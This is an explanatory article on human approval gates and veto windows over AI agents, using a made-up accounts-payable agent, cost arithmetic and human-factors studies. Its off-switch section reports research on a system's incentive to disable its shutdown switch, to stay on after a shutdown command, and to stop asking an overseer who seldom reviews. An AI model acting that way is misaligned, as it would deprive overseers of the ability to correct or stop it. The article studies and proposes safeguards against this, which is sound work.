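# Human approval and veto over automated actions: how the gates work, why they fail and how to make them count

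## What approval gates and veto windows are

An approval gate is a point where an automated system stops and acts only if a person approves. A veto window is a period in which a person can stop an action the system has announced; otherwise it goes ahead. Engineers described both in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and pilots and bank clerks have worked with versions of them for decades. Many more people now encounter them because companies use AI agents, programs that operate other software to carry out tasks such as sending messages, changing files and moving money. People often call either arrangement a "human in the loop", a term that doesn't distinguish gates from windows.

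In a made-up example, a company runs an agent in accounts payable, the office that pays its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and makes about 300 proposals a day. A proposal is an action that the agent has chosen and put before a person, such as paying an invoice, booking a credit note or changing a supplier's bank details. The approver is the person whose yes or no decides whether the action runs. One proposal in 1,000 would cause harm if it ran, so the agent makes a harmful proposal about once every three or four days.

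At four o'clock on a Wednesday, the agent proposes to pay 48,000 euros to a regular supplier, into an account that first appeared in an email a fraudster sent that morning.

Suppose the company uses an approval gate. If the approver is at her desk, she notices the new account, phones the supplier and refuses the payment. If she is out sick, the proposal sits in the queue through Thursday and Friday. The fraudster isn't paid, but neither are the honest suppliers whose invoices are in the same queue, and by the following week some of them are calling about their money.

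With a two-hour veto window on the same afternoon, the approver still refuses the fraudulent payment if she is at her desk, and the money stays in the account. If she is ill, the payment goes out at six o'clock, as do all the legitimate ones, which arrive on time.

A yes or a no has the same effect at an approval gate as it does in a veto window. But if nobody answers, a gate blocks the action and a window lets it go ahead. This matters even if the approver works hard all day. If she gets through 200 of 300 proposed payments, the other 100 wait at a gate but go out unread with a window.

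### The parts of a gate

Gates and windows have the same eight parts, and it is easiest to take them in the order in which a proposal meets them.

The *trigger* is the condition that makes the system stop. The system might stop for every action, every payment above 5,000 euros, or every change of bank details. The approver never sees actions that don't meet the condition, so with a 5,000 euro threshold, even a flawless approver cannot stop a fraud split into ten payments of 4,900 euros.

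The *proposal* is the full action as the machine would execute it, including the payee, account number, amount and date. The *display* is what the approver sees of it. The approver decides based on the display, but the system executes the proposal, and the two can easily differ. A screen may show the supplier's name, the invoice number and the sum but leave the account number behind a link, when the account number is the only thing wrong with the payment. Or the agent may have written the summary itself, so its misreading of the email is repeated in the text that should have exposed it.

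The *approver* needs the right to refuse and has to be reachable. Some firms want two approvers for large sums and also have to decide whether one refusal is enough to block the action.

The *deadline* is when the system stops waiting for an answer, and the *default* is what it does then. An approval gate may have no deadline, or one after which the proposal lapses. A veto window always has a deadline, and its default is to act. The quickest way to tell which of the two a company has is to check the default, because product labels are unreliable. A setting called "approval required" is a veto window if it lets requests pass after an hour without an answer. Some systems send the proposal to a second person at the deadline, which is sensible but only postpones the need for a default, because the second person may not answer either.

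*Execution* should mean that the system carries out the action the approver saw, but the action may have changed since then. If someone edits the supplier's record between her approval on Wednesday and the payment run on Thursday, the system will make a different payment from the one she approved. With a veto window, an objection can no longer stop the action after execution. If the payment goes out at six and someone objects a minute later, the company has to ask its bank for the money back.

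The last part is the *record* of what the agent proposed, what the screen showed, who answered and when, and what ran. A useful record distinguishes a refusal from a request that expired unanswered, and an approval from an action that went ahead because nobody objected. If a log marks every completed payment "approved", it will attribute decisions to an approver who never responded.

Approval gates and veto windows also exist outside accounts payable. In a cockpit, the flight computer follows a changed route only after a pilot presses the execute key, while some aircraft have an emergency mode that starts a descent automatically if the pilot doesn't respond to its warnings. In a payments office, a transfer goes out only after a second clerk releases it, while an announced direct debit goes through on its date unless someone blocks it. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, can wait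 for a developer's approval before deleting a directory, or it can announce a change to the shared code and merge it an hour later unless a colleague objects.

### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, place both arrangements on lists of "levels of automation". The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, and theirs is the version most people cite. In paraphrase:

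| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
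| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Level 5 is the approval gate, where the computer carries out the action if a person approves it. At level 4, the clerk reads the suggestion and makes the transfer herself, typing in the account number. At level 5 she only approves the transfer, so she no longer does the manual work during which she might notice something wrong.

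Level 6 is the veto window. In the 1978 version of the scale, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. In the 2000 version, the person has "a restricted time". Neither version specifies a length, so a two-hour window to veto an invoice and a 15-second window to veto a missile launch are both level 6. The Patriot air-defence system, in one of its modes, gave operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement before it fired. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen whose aircraft the operators had not recognised as friendly in the time they had.

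Older writing, much of it about aviation, calls level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*. The second term can be confusing in a finance department, where an "exception" is an invoice that doesn't match its order, and managing by exception means that staff review only those invoices. That determines which invoices trigger a review, but not the default if nobody responds. An office could send only the mismatched invoices to a person and still hold each one until she approves it.

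#### Blended decision making

At level 5 of the ten-level list, the person answers yes or no to one suggestion. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, drew up a different list based on who monitors the situation, generates options, selects one and implements it. At one of their levels, *blended decision making*, the computer generates a list of options, selects one and carries it out if the person consents. The person may instead choose another option from the list or supply her own, and the computer then carries it out.

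At level 5, the approver who refuses the 48,000-euro payment stops it but still has to work out what to do about the unpaid invoice. Under blended decision making, her screen might show the payment to the new account as the agent's choice, with two alternatives under it, paying into the account already on file or holding the invoice until someone has phoned the supplier. She can pick either alternative or type in something else, and the agent does it. Both are approval gates because nothing runs without her consent, but refusing takes less work in the blended version. That seems likely to matter at the end of a long queue, though this is an inference from the design and not part of the definition.

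"Level 6" can mean blended decision making, which is sixth on Endsley and Kaber's list, or the veto window, which is sixth on the older list. Endsley and Kaber's list has no level with a timed veto. The nearest is supervisory control, where the computer does the work and the person watches and steps in if necessary. Researchers have also used these levels as conditions in laboratory experiments. For Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people ran a simulated control task while monitoring a gauge. Blended decision making and supervisory control were two of the five levels they worked at.

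#### Decision-making with veto

"Decision-making with veto" describes level 6, in which the system decides and acts unless a person objects in time. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) sets out five levels of automation. The second is "executes with human approval", and the third, which closely matches level 6, is "executes if no human vetoes". Both are taken from earlier work by Endsley (1987).

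In their account, at the lower of those two levels, the approval gate, the machine ranks the alternatives and shows the person only the best one. She makes the final decision, but without first comparing the options herself, as she normally would. At the higher level, the veto, the machine makes the decision too, and she keeps the power to correct it.

Simmler and Frischknecht add that decisions at the veto level "still require human consent", given after the system has decided instead of before. This seems too generous. Someone who reads the announcement and lets it stand has arguably consented, but the payment also goes out if that person is at home with a fever and never sees the announcement. A veto window requires only that nobody objects, which is weaker than consent, especially when a company later has to show that a person made the decision.

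The other half of their taxonomy separately rates the technical system's *autonomy*, meaning how independent and hard to trace it is, on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, a person can follow every step and the same input always produces the same output. The next levels are systems that are opaque, systems whose output varies and systems that learn, and the highest is "open" systems that also gather their own data from outside. This rating is useful because the level of automation records who makes the final decision, but not how hard that decision is to make. For example, a payment script with fixed rules and an agent that reads suppliers' emails can have identical approval gates. An approver can work out why the script proposed a payment but often cannot do the same for the agent, and a stranger may have written part of what the agent read.

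#### How far to trust the lists

The lists are good for naming things, but researchers dispute whether they help a designer decide what to build. In a reply to Kaber's comments on their work, Jamieson and Skraaning challenge the belief that lists of levels are useful for design. They agree with him on many points, including that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems of people who design real systems. On that view, a designer who knows that the accounts-payable agent sits at level 5 knows what happens when nobody answers, but not whether the approver will catch the fraud.

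Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of *out-of-the-loop* work, along with monitoring a process and waiting for a critical event. By their classification, an approver who only presses yes or no is not "in the loop" and is exposed to the usual hazards of being outside it, such as relying on the machine's output instead of checking for herself (automation bias) or checking too seldom (complacency).

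### Measuring what the approver does

Four rates describe how a gate performs. The *base rate* is the share of proposals that are harmful before anyone reviews them. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses, and the remaining share is the unsafe approval rate. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless proposals that she refuses. The *refusal rate* is the share of all proposals that she refuses. Under blended decision making, choosing a different option counts as refusing the agent's proposal.

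Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the approver in accounts payable stops 80% of harmful proposals and 2% of harmless ones. An average batch of 1,000 then looks like this, with fractions because a single batch contains only one harmful proposal and she either stops it or doesn't:

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 20 | 979 | 999 |
| All | 20.8 | 979.2 | 1,000 |

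The base rate is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is 0.8 out of 1, or 80%, which leaves an unsafe approval rate of 20%. The false refusal rate is 20 out of 999, about 2%, and the refusal rate is 20.8 out of 1,000, or 2.08%. The rates fit together in one line:

refusal rate = (base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false refusal rate)

With a base rate this low, the first term is close to zero. Only about one refusal in 26 stops any harm, and the rest delay legitimate payments. An approver who says yes to everything is right 999 times in 1,000.

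Because harmful proposals are so rare, the refusal rate also barely changes when an approver stops catching them. Managers may still take it as a sign of vigilance, since it is easy to get from any log. Over a year of 250 working days, the agent makes 75,000 proposals, of which 75 are harmful. An approver who catches 80% of the harmful proposals and refuses 2% of the harmless ones refuses about 1,560 in total, or 2.08%, and lets 15 harmful ones through. If she stops catching harmful proposals but still refuses 2% of the harmless ones, she refuses about 1,500, or 2.00%, and lets all 75 through. Few managers would notice 60 fewer refusals in a year, though all 60 would have stopped harmful proposals.

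Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which proposals were harmful, including those the approver let through. A company can wait for the losses to surface, which may take months for a well-made fraud. Or it can run seeded tests, in which it plants harmful proposals in the queue to see whether the approver stops them. The system never carries out the planted proposals, even if the approver lets them through.

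Unanswered proposals need a separate column in these counts. If nobody looks at a harmful proposal during a veto window, it goes ahead and correctly lowers the detection rate. At an approval gate, the same proposal lapses, so no money is lost, but nobody has detected the harm. A company that records the lapse as a refusal will overestimate how well its approver detects harmful proposals.

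## Working out whether an action needs a gate

An approval gate takes reviewer time on every proposal but helps only when the proposal is harmful. In accounts payable, the approver reviews 300 proposals a day to stop, at best, one harmful action every three or four days. Some arithmetic shows whether the gate is worth the money.

Take a single proposal, and call the base rate *p* and the average loss from a harmful action *L*. Without a gate, the company loses p × L per proposal on average. With a gate, it still loses L whenever the approver misses a harmful proposal, and it takes on two new costs. It pays for the review, *c*, every time. It also pays *B* whenever she refuses a harmless proposal, because someone has to sort out the mistake and the supplier gets the money late. If *d* is her detection rate and *f* her false refusal rate, the two totals are:

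without a gate: p × L

with a gate: p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × B + c

The gate pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × B + c

For the accounts-payable agent, p is 0.001. Suppose that a harmful action costs $2,000 on average and a false refusal $5, and that the approver spends 16.3 seconds on each proposal at $60 an hour, or about $0.27. The result then depends on how well she reviews:

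| Per proposal | Rested approver | Tired approver |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 45% | 5% |
| False refusal rate (f) | 8.3% | 3% |
| Loss prevented | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| Cost of false refusals | $0.41 | $0.15 |
| Cost of review | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Net gain, before rounding the rows above | $0.21 | −$0.32 |

Over a year of 75,000 proposals, the gate gains about $16,000 with the rested approver and loses about $24,000 with the tired one. The approvers' rates are illustrative and come from different studies. The 45% comes from work on what the approver's screen shows, and the 5% from work on how often approvers get requests, so the table doesn't compare the same person rested and tired.

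The gate has a thin margin even when the approver is rested. It breaks even at a detection rate of 34%, and it would lose money if each false refusal cost $10 instead of $5. False refusals cost more than her time does, but a budget for the gate would probably list only her time.

A gate can never prevent more than p × L, so if review costs more than that, the gate isn't worth having even with a flawless approver. This check rules out many gates before anyone has measured an approver. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If errors don't spread, its rule is to review everything when the harm is greater and nothing when it is smaller. But the rule assumes that review catches every error, so it would keep the tired approver's gate, where the expected harm of $2 is well above the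 $0.27 cost of review.

The same model is more useful when unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed mistakes, so that errors spread. Some review can then be worthwhile even if one action's expected harm is below the cost of reviewing it. In the model's illustration, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four-fifths. The model is conceptual and wasn't estimated from data.

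### Reversibility and reach

The loss L is what the company still can't recover after trying to undo the action, plus the cost of trying. L can be very different from the amount of money in a proposal. For example, paying a supplier 48,000 euros one day early costs almost nothing. L also depends on the action's reach, meaning how many payments, records or people it affects.

Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details to a fraudster's account. The change looks reversible because correcting the details takes a minute, but the payments that follow from it may not be. If the company pays that supplier $12,000 a week and nobody notices for four weeks, it will have sent the fraudster $48,000, and the bank may not be able to recover any of it.

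Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a wrong one would do. In accounts payable, the sorting might look like this:

| | One payment or record | Many payments or records |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Booking a credit note: no gate | Relabelling a month of invoices: no gate if a saved copy can restore them |
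| Hard to undo | Paying into a new account: gate | Releasing a whole payment run: gate, or don't let the agent do it |

In one design, software first blocks the actions that the company never allows, then lets through the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Its designers warn that overly broad categories delay safe actions, while very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It adds that companies can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which in the test means that p has fallen. A company can show this much sooner for common harms than for rare ones. After 3,000 proposals with no harmful ones, it can be about 95% confident that the base rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that it would have noticed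 any harm and that the agent's work hasn't changed. At 300 proposals a day, this takes ten working days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million proposals, or 40 years.

An average can also be the wrong guide when a single loss would finish the company. The test treats one loss of $1 million the same as 500 losses of $2,000, but a company can survive the small ones. Suppose the agent proposes 500 payment runs a year, and one in a million would empty the company's account, at a cost of $1 million. With the rested approver and the same review costs as before, a gate prevents $0.45 of loss per proposal and costs $0.69, so it fails the test. But for a shortfall of only about $120 a year, the company cuts its yearly chance of ruin from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 3,600. Many owners would accept this, just as they buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

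This argument still depends on the approver catching harmful actions. With the tired approver, the chance of ruin falls only to about 1 in 2,100. It would then be better to reduce L directly, for example by capping what the agent can pay out in a day. Huang and Zhou call this "blast radius control" and nest several limits, from a restricted set of files to a budget cap. These limits also help with actions that are harmless one at a time but harmful together, such as a fraud split into payments too small to trigger the gate.

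### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent may have evidence about how risky a particular proposal is, but the test so far has treated all proposals as equally risky. An invoice that matches its order to the cent, for example, is probably safer than one with a new account number. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out how a program should use such evidence.

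His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It made the estimate with a text classifier he initially trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing. If the user was too busy to answer, it withdrew the question and took no action.

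To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may or may not act and the user may or may not want it to. If *q* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of each choice is a weighted average:

acting: q × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − q) × (value of an unwanted action)

doing nothing: q × (value of failing to help) + (1 − q) × (value of rightly staying out of the way)

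These are two straight lines when plotted against q, and acting is better above the threshold where they cross. The threshold varies with the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm, and drops when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, but worse when the user does, because the question is a nuisance. This normally gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. Horvitz let users set these thresholds directly instead of putting a value on each outcome.

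The same method works for an invoice, with q as the probability that the payment is harmless. Suppose that leaving a legitimate invoice unpaid costs $5, the same as a false refusal, and keep the other costs from before:

| Approver | Leave it unpaid if q is | Ask her if q is | Pay without asking if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | below 5.4% | 5.4% to 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| Rested (d = 45%, f = 8.3%) | below 99.61% | 99.61% to 99.92% | above 99.92% |
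| Tired (d = 5%, f = 3%) | below 99.75% | never | above 99.75% |

An average proposal is 99.9% likely to be harmless, which falls just inside the range where the agent should ask the rested approver. This agrees with the earlier test. There is no such range for the tired approver, who will almost certainly approve the invoice, so an agent that isn't sure enough to pay it does better to leave it alone.

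The rested approver's range is also very narrow, and an agent is unlikely to be able to tell 99.6% from 99.9% reliably. A company would probably do better to sort proposals into a few classes and measure the base rate in each.

An agent can also look for more evidence before it asks, for instance by checking the new account number against the supplier's old invoices. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer or ask a busy person. The best policy in the model is to ask after a set number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty for asking. In the paper's example, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

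### The off-switch game

Horvitz's program asks because its designer gave it a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses a separate problem: whether a system would keep letting people stop it if it could choose. The paper models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

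A robot with a fixed objective usually scores nothing once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch unless it expects the human never to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead designed a robot that tries to maximise the action's value to the human but is uncertain what that value is. The human knows the value, so the robot can learn about it from whether she allows the action or switches the robot off.

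Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, gives an example of how the robot gains by asking. Rob, a software assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice accepts, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

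The gain of 8 is the 40% chance that the booking is bad multiplied by the average harm of 20 if it is. This is p × L in the gate test, assuming that asking uses no resources and the approver is never wrong. Under those assumptions, asking never lowers the expected result, and it raises that result whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

#### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make errors, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

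gain = σ² × (how strongly her answers track the value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's approval depends closely on whether the action is good. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If she approves everything and the robot already expects the action to be good, both terms are zero and asking gains nothing. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong.

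*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of wrong answers can make asking worse than acting. In its version of the example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is then worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. In the first example, where Rob was much less sure, asking is better unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

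*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which a system that acts on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. This supports letting a well-informed system overrule an unreliable person. Neth objects that the system's confidence may be wrong. The off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers fail to specify what people want, but giving the system accurate starting beliefs about those wants is probably as hard as specifying them. He imagines a system so sure of its plan to stop climate change that it acts without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

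Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that if programmers make a mistake in a system's model of what people value, the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command can disappear. He argued for designs in which obedience depends on one small module that someone has checked, rather than on the whole model being right.

A robot that is too confident is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty also causes trouble because the robot gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it actually didn't know.

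#### Repeated requests and missing information

The original game has one round and no penalty for asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave relaxed both assumptions. Over 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a bad action and receives a shutdown command can score higher by staying on and proposing something else. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because she can then reject the action without switching the robot off. An approver in accounts payable needs the same choice, so that refusing one invoice doesn't stop the agent from processing the rest. When each question carries a penalty, the best robot no longer asks about every action. Freedman and Gleave think this may be what people want, since an assistant that asked before picking up every mug would be useless.

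The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code suits. Modern code crashes the old system, a loss of 5, while old code fails on the new system, a loss of 1. If the assistant always asks, the best expected payoff is 1, even though the person never makes a mistake. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff is 1.75.

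Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone. A company might therefore ask what the approver can find out that the agent can't. An approver who phones the supplier has new information, but one who has only the agent's summary probably doesn't. In some of their cases, though, giving the human more information made it best for the assistant to ask less often.

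*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which an agent chooses whether to ask while a person chooses whether to look. The person can intervene only if the agent asks and she is looking. In a simulated grid with lava, the agent learned to ask and the person learned to look only near the lava, and the agent finished its task without entering it. Software played the person and picked at random among the safe moves, so even crude corrections helped when they came at the right moments.

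That cooperation depends on the person continuing to oversee the agent. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models asking as carrying a penalty and finds that the agent never asks if it expects the person not to oversee. An agent trained alongside the tired approver could learn to stop sending her proposals, including the dangerous ones.

One response is to make deference a separate goal that outranks the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this by ranking five goals, including deference, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth, with the task last. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices can take a simpler approach and have its payment system reject any transfer that lacks a required approval, so the agent can't skip the gate even when it calculates that paying is better.

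## Choosing between approval and veto

The expected-loss test assumed that someone looks at every proposal. When nobody does, the cost depends on whether the proposal waits or runs.

### Proposals that nobody answers

Call the average cost of leaving a proposal waiting *D*. It covers late fees, lost discounts and the time someone spends on the phone with a supplier who wants to be paid. An unanswered proposal costs D at a gate. In a veto window it runs, which costs p × L on average, or $2.00 for the accounts-payable agent (a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000). If the approver performs equally well under both arrangements on the proposals she does read, those proposals cost the same either way, and the gate is better when:

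D < p × L

The share of proposals that go unanswered affects how much the choice between approval and veto matters, but not which is better. If D is $0.50 and 100 proposals a day go unanswered, the gate saves $150 a day.

The cost of delay, D, grows with the wait, while the expected loss from letting the action run, p × L, stays the same. If each working hour of delay costs $0.25 per proposal, the gate is better for absences of up to eight hours. If the approver is away for a week of 40 working hours, a proposal that arrived on the first morning has cost $10 by the time she returns, five times the $2 expected loss from letting it run. A company with a gate therefore needs a stand-in who can answer within a day.

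The better choice can also differ between proposals in the same queue. Suppose a $5,000 invoice matches its order exactly and carries a 2% discount that expires tonight. Waiting until tomorrow would cost $100, far more than the expected loss from paying, so a veto window is better. But suppose one in 50 payments to a newly changed bank account is fraudulent, and a typical fraud costs $48,000. The expected loss is then $960 per payment. Few suppliers would charge that much for a few days' delay, so approval is better for these payments.

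The comparison depends on several assumptions. One is that unanswered proposals are no more dangerous than the rest. A fraudster who knows about a two-hour window can send his email late on Friday afternoon, and if one in 200 unanswered proposals is harmful, p × L rises to $10. Another is that the approver reviews a backlog as carefully as her usual workload. After a week away she has 1,500 proposals to read, which takes almost seven hours at 16.3 seconds each, and she may start approving them without reading them properly.

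The comparison also leaves out the delay that the window causes. If nobody can release a payment early, a two-hour window delays all 300 payments, at a cost of $0.50 each. Like the basic test, the comparison leaves out the risk of ruin.

#### If people review better under one arrangement

The assumption of equal detection matters most. If *u* is the share of proposals that go unanswered, and the approver's detection rate on the ones she reads differs between the two arrangements, the gate is better when:

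D < p × L × [1 + ((1 − u) ÷ u) × (detection at the gate − detection in the window)]

This still treats false refusals and review time as equal. For the accounts-payable agent, the gate is better if D is below these amounts:

| Detection on proposals she reads | A third go unanswered | 5% go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points higher at the gate | $2.40 | $5.80 |
| Equal | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 points higher in the window | $1.60 | Gate never better |

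A difference of 10 percentage points barely moves the threshold when a third of proposals go unanswered. It can decide the choice between approval and veto when only 5% do, because the approver reads nearly everything and the default rarely applies. A well-staffed office should therefore care more about which arrangement makes people review better.

### Whether people catch more at a gate or in a window

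Either result is plausible. An approver at a gate has to respond to every proposal, which should make her look at each one. But that includes the 999 harmless ones, and with a veto window she could spend that time on the few that look odd.

Asking people for consent doesn't ensure that they notice a problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios, each with a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

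Some conflicts were in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper from the same research, gives the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other conflicts, the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot didn't expect. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting these conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

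Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains how this can happen. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications that should change if the system is doing what they asked, instead of scanning all the instruments. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. The pilot sees the new runway, as expected, and has no reason to look for missing restrictions. An approver in accounts payable could make the same mistake if the agent's proposal to pay an invoice also replaced the supplier's bank details for all future payments. She would check the supplier and the amount, find both correct and approve the whole proposal, including the new bank details.

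In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error because similar-looking numbers cluttered the page. In a 1999 study, a system that loaded controllers' instructions straight into the flight computer made pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice the impossible "descent", and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time troubleshooting the autopilot because they presumed it was faulty.

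Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automated systems contributed to poor detection, as did high trust in air traffic control. Warning an approver that the agent is unreliable is therefore probably not enough to make her effective.

These pilots all worked under management by consent, so the studies don't show whether they would have caught more with a veto.

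#### Direct comparisons

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval and veto with people who supervised up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that approval gave the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust, and cites a 2004 follow-up as further support. But *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006) reports that the follow-up found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also co-wrote the 2007 review, so the advantage of approval looks less secure than the review suggests.

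Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people were assigned to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it displayed a box that let the operator veto the action. At the next level down, the computer predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested schedule changes, but the operator armed and fired the weapons. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected events and another with 13.

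The levels of automation made no clear difference with seven events, but with 13, the people who received scheduling suggestions did worse than everyone else, including those with no such help. They became preoccupied with possible bottlenecks later in the mission and kept asking to postpone targets, which added to their workload.

The participants wrongly destroyed eight targets, usually because they missed a message cancelling the strike. Seven of these mistakes came in the busier sessions. The veto and manual groups both made more of them than people at the two middle levels, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell interpret the veto group's mistakes as automation bias. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the mistakes of the manual group, who had no automated firing decision to rely on.

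They also treat the scheduling suggestions as the closest match to management by consent, and conclude that consent produced the worst performance. But nobody in the experiment used an approval gate for weapons, so the result is better evidence that a distracting display hurts performance than that asking for approval does.

Operators can also let the automation's mistakes through when their consent is required, a failure people usually fear from a veto. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, operators could accept a combat aircraft's plan, reject it or submit their own. The plans were usually right, and operators got into the habit of accepting them. At higher levels of automation, the aircraft destroyed more things that weren't targets.

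Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, sometimes cited in this debate, didn't test a timed veto at any of its levels of automation. Under normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying them out themselves. The machine carries out the actions with both approval gates and veto windows, so this is no reason to prefer one to the other.

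A finance department can't tell from these studies which arrangement will catch more fraud. The participants worked in short sessions with frequent problems, while the approver in accounts payable sees one harmful proposal every three or four days for years. A company could run its own comparison with seeded tests, but it would need about 370 harmful proposals under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 45% detection rate from a 35% one at the usual 5% significance level. With three people per condition, the aircraft experiment could have shown only a much larger difference.

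#### Mixing the two

Since the safer default varies between proposals, a company may want to require approval for changed bank accounts and use a veto window for everything else. Mixing the two could confuse the approver. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which people assigned jobs to unmanned aircraft and then planned new routes for them. Each task had either a low or a high level of automation. People finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was low and the other high.

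In a busier follow-up, people again did better on several tasks when the levels of automation were similar. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to people losing track of what the automation was set to do. Their levels weren't approval and veto, but the same mistake could happen in accounts payable. An approver might leave a suspicious payment until morning, thinking it will wait for approval, when it will go out at six unless someone vetoes it. Separate queues, each labelled with what happens if nobody responds, would make that less likely.

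### How long a veto window should be

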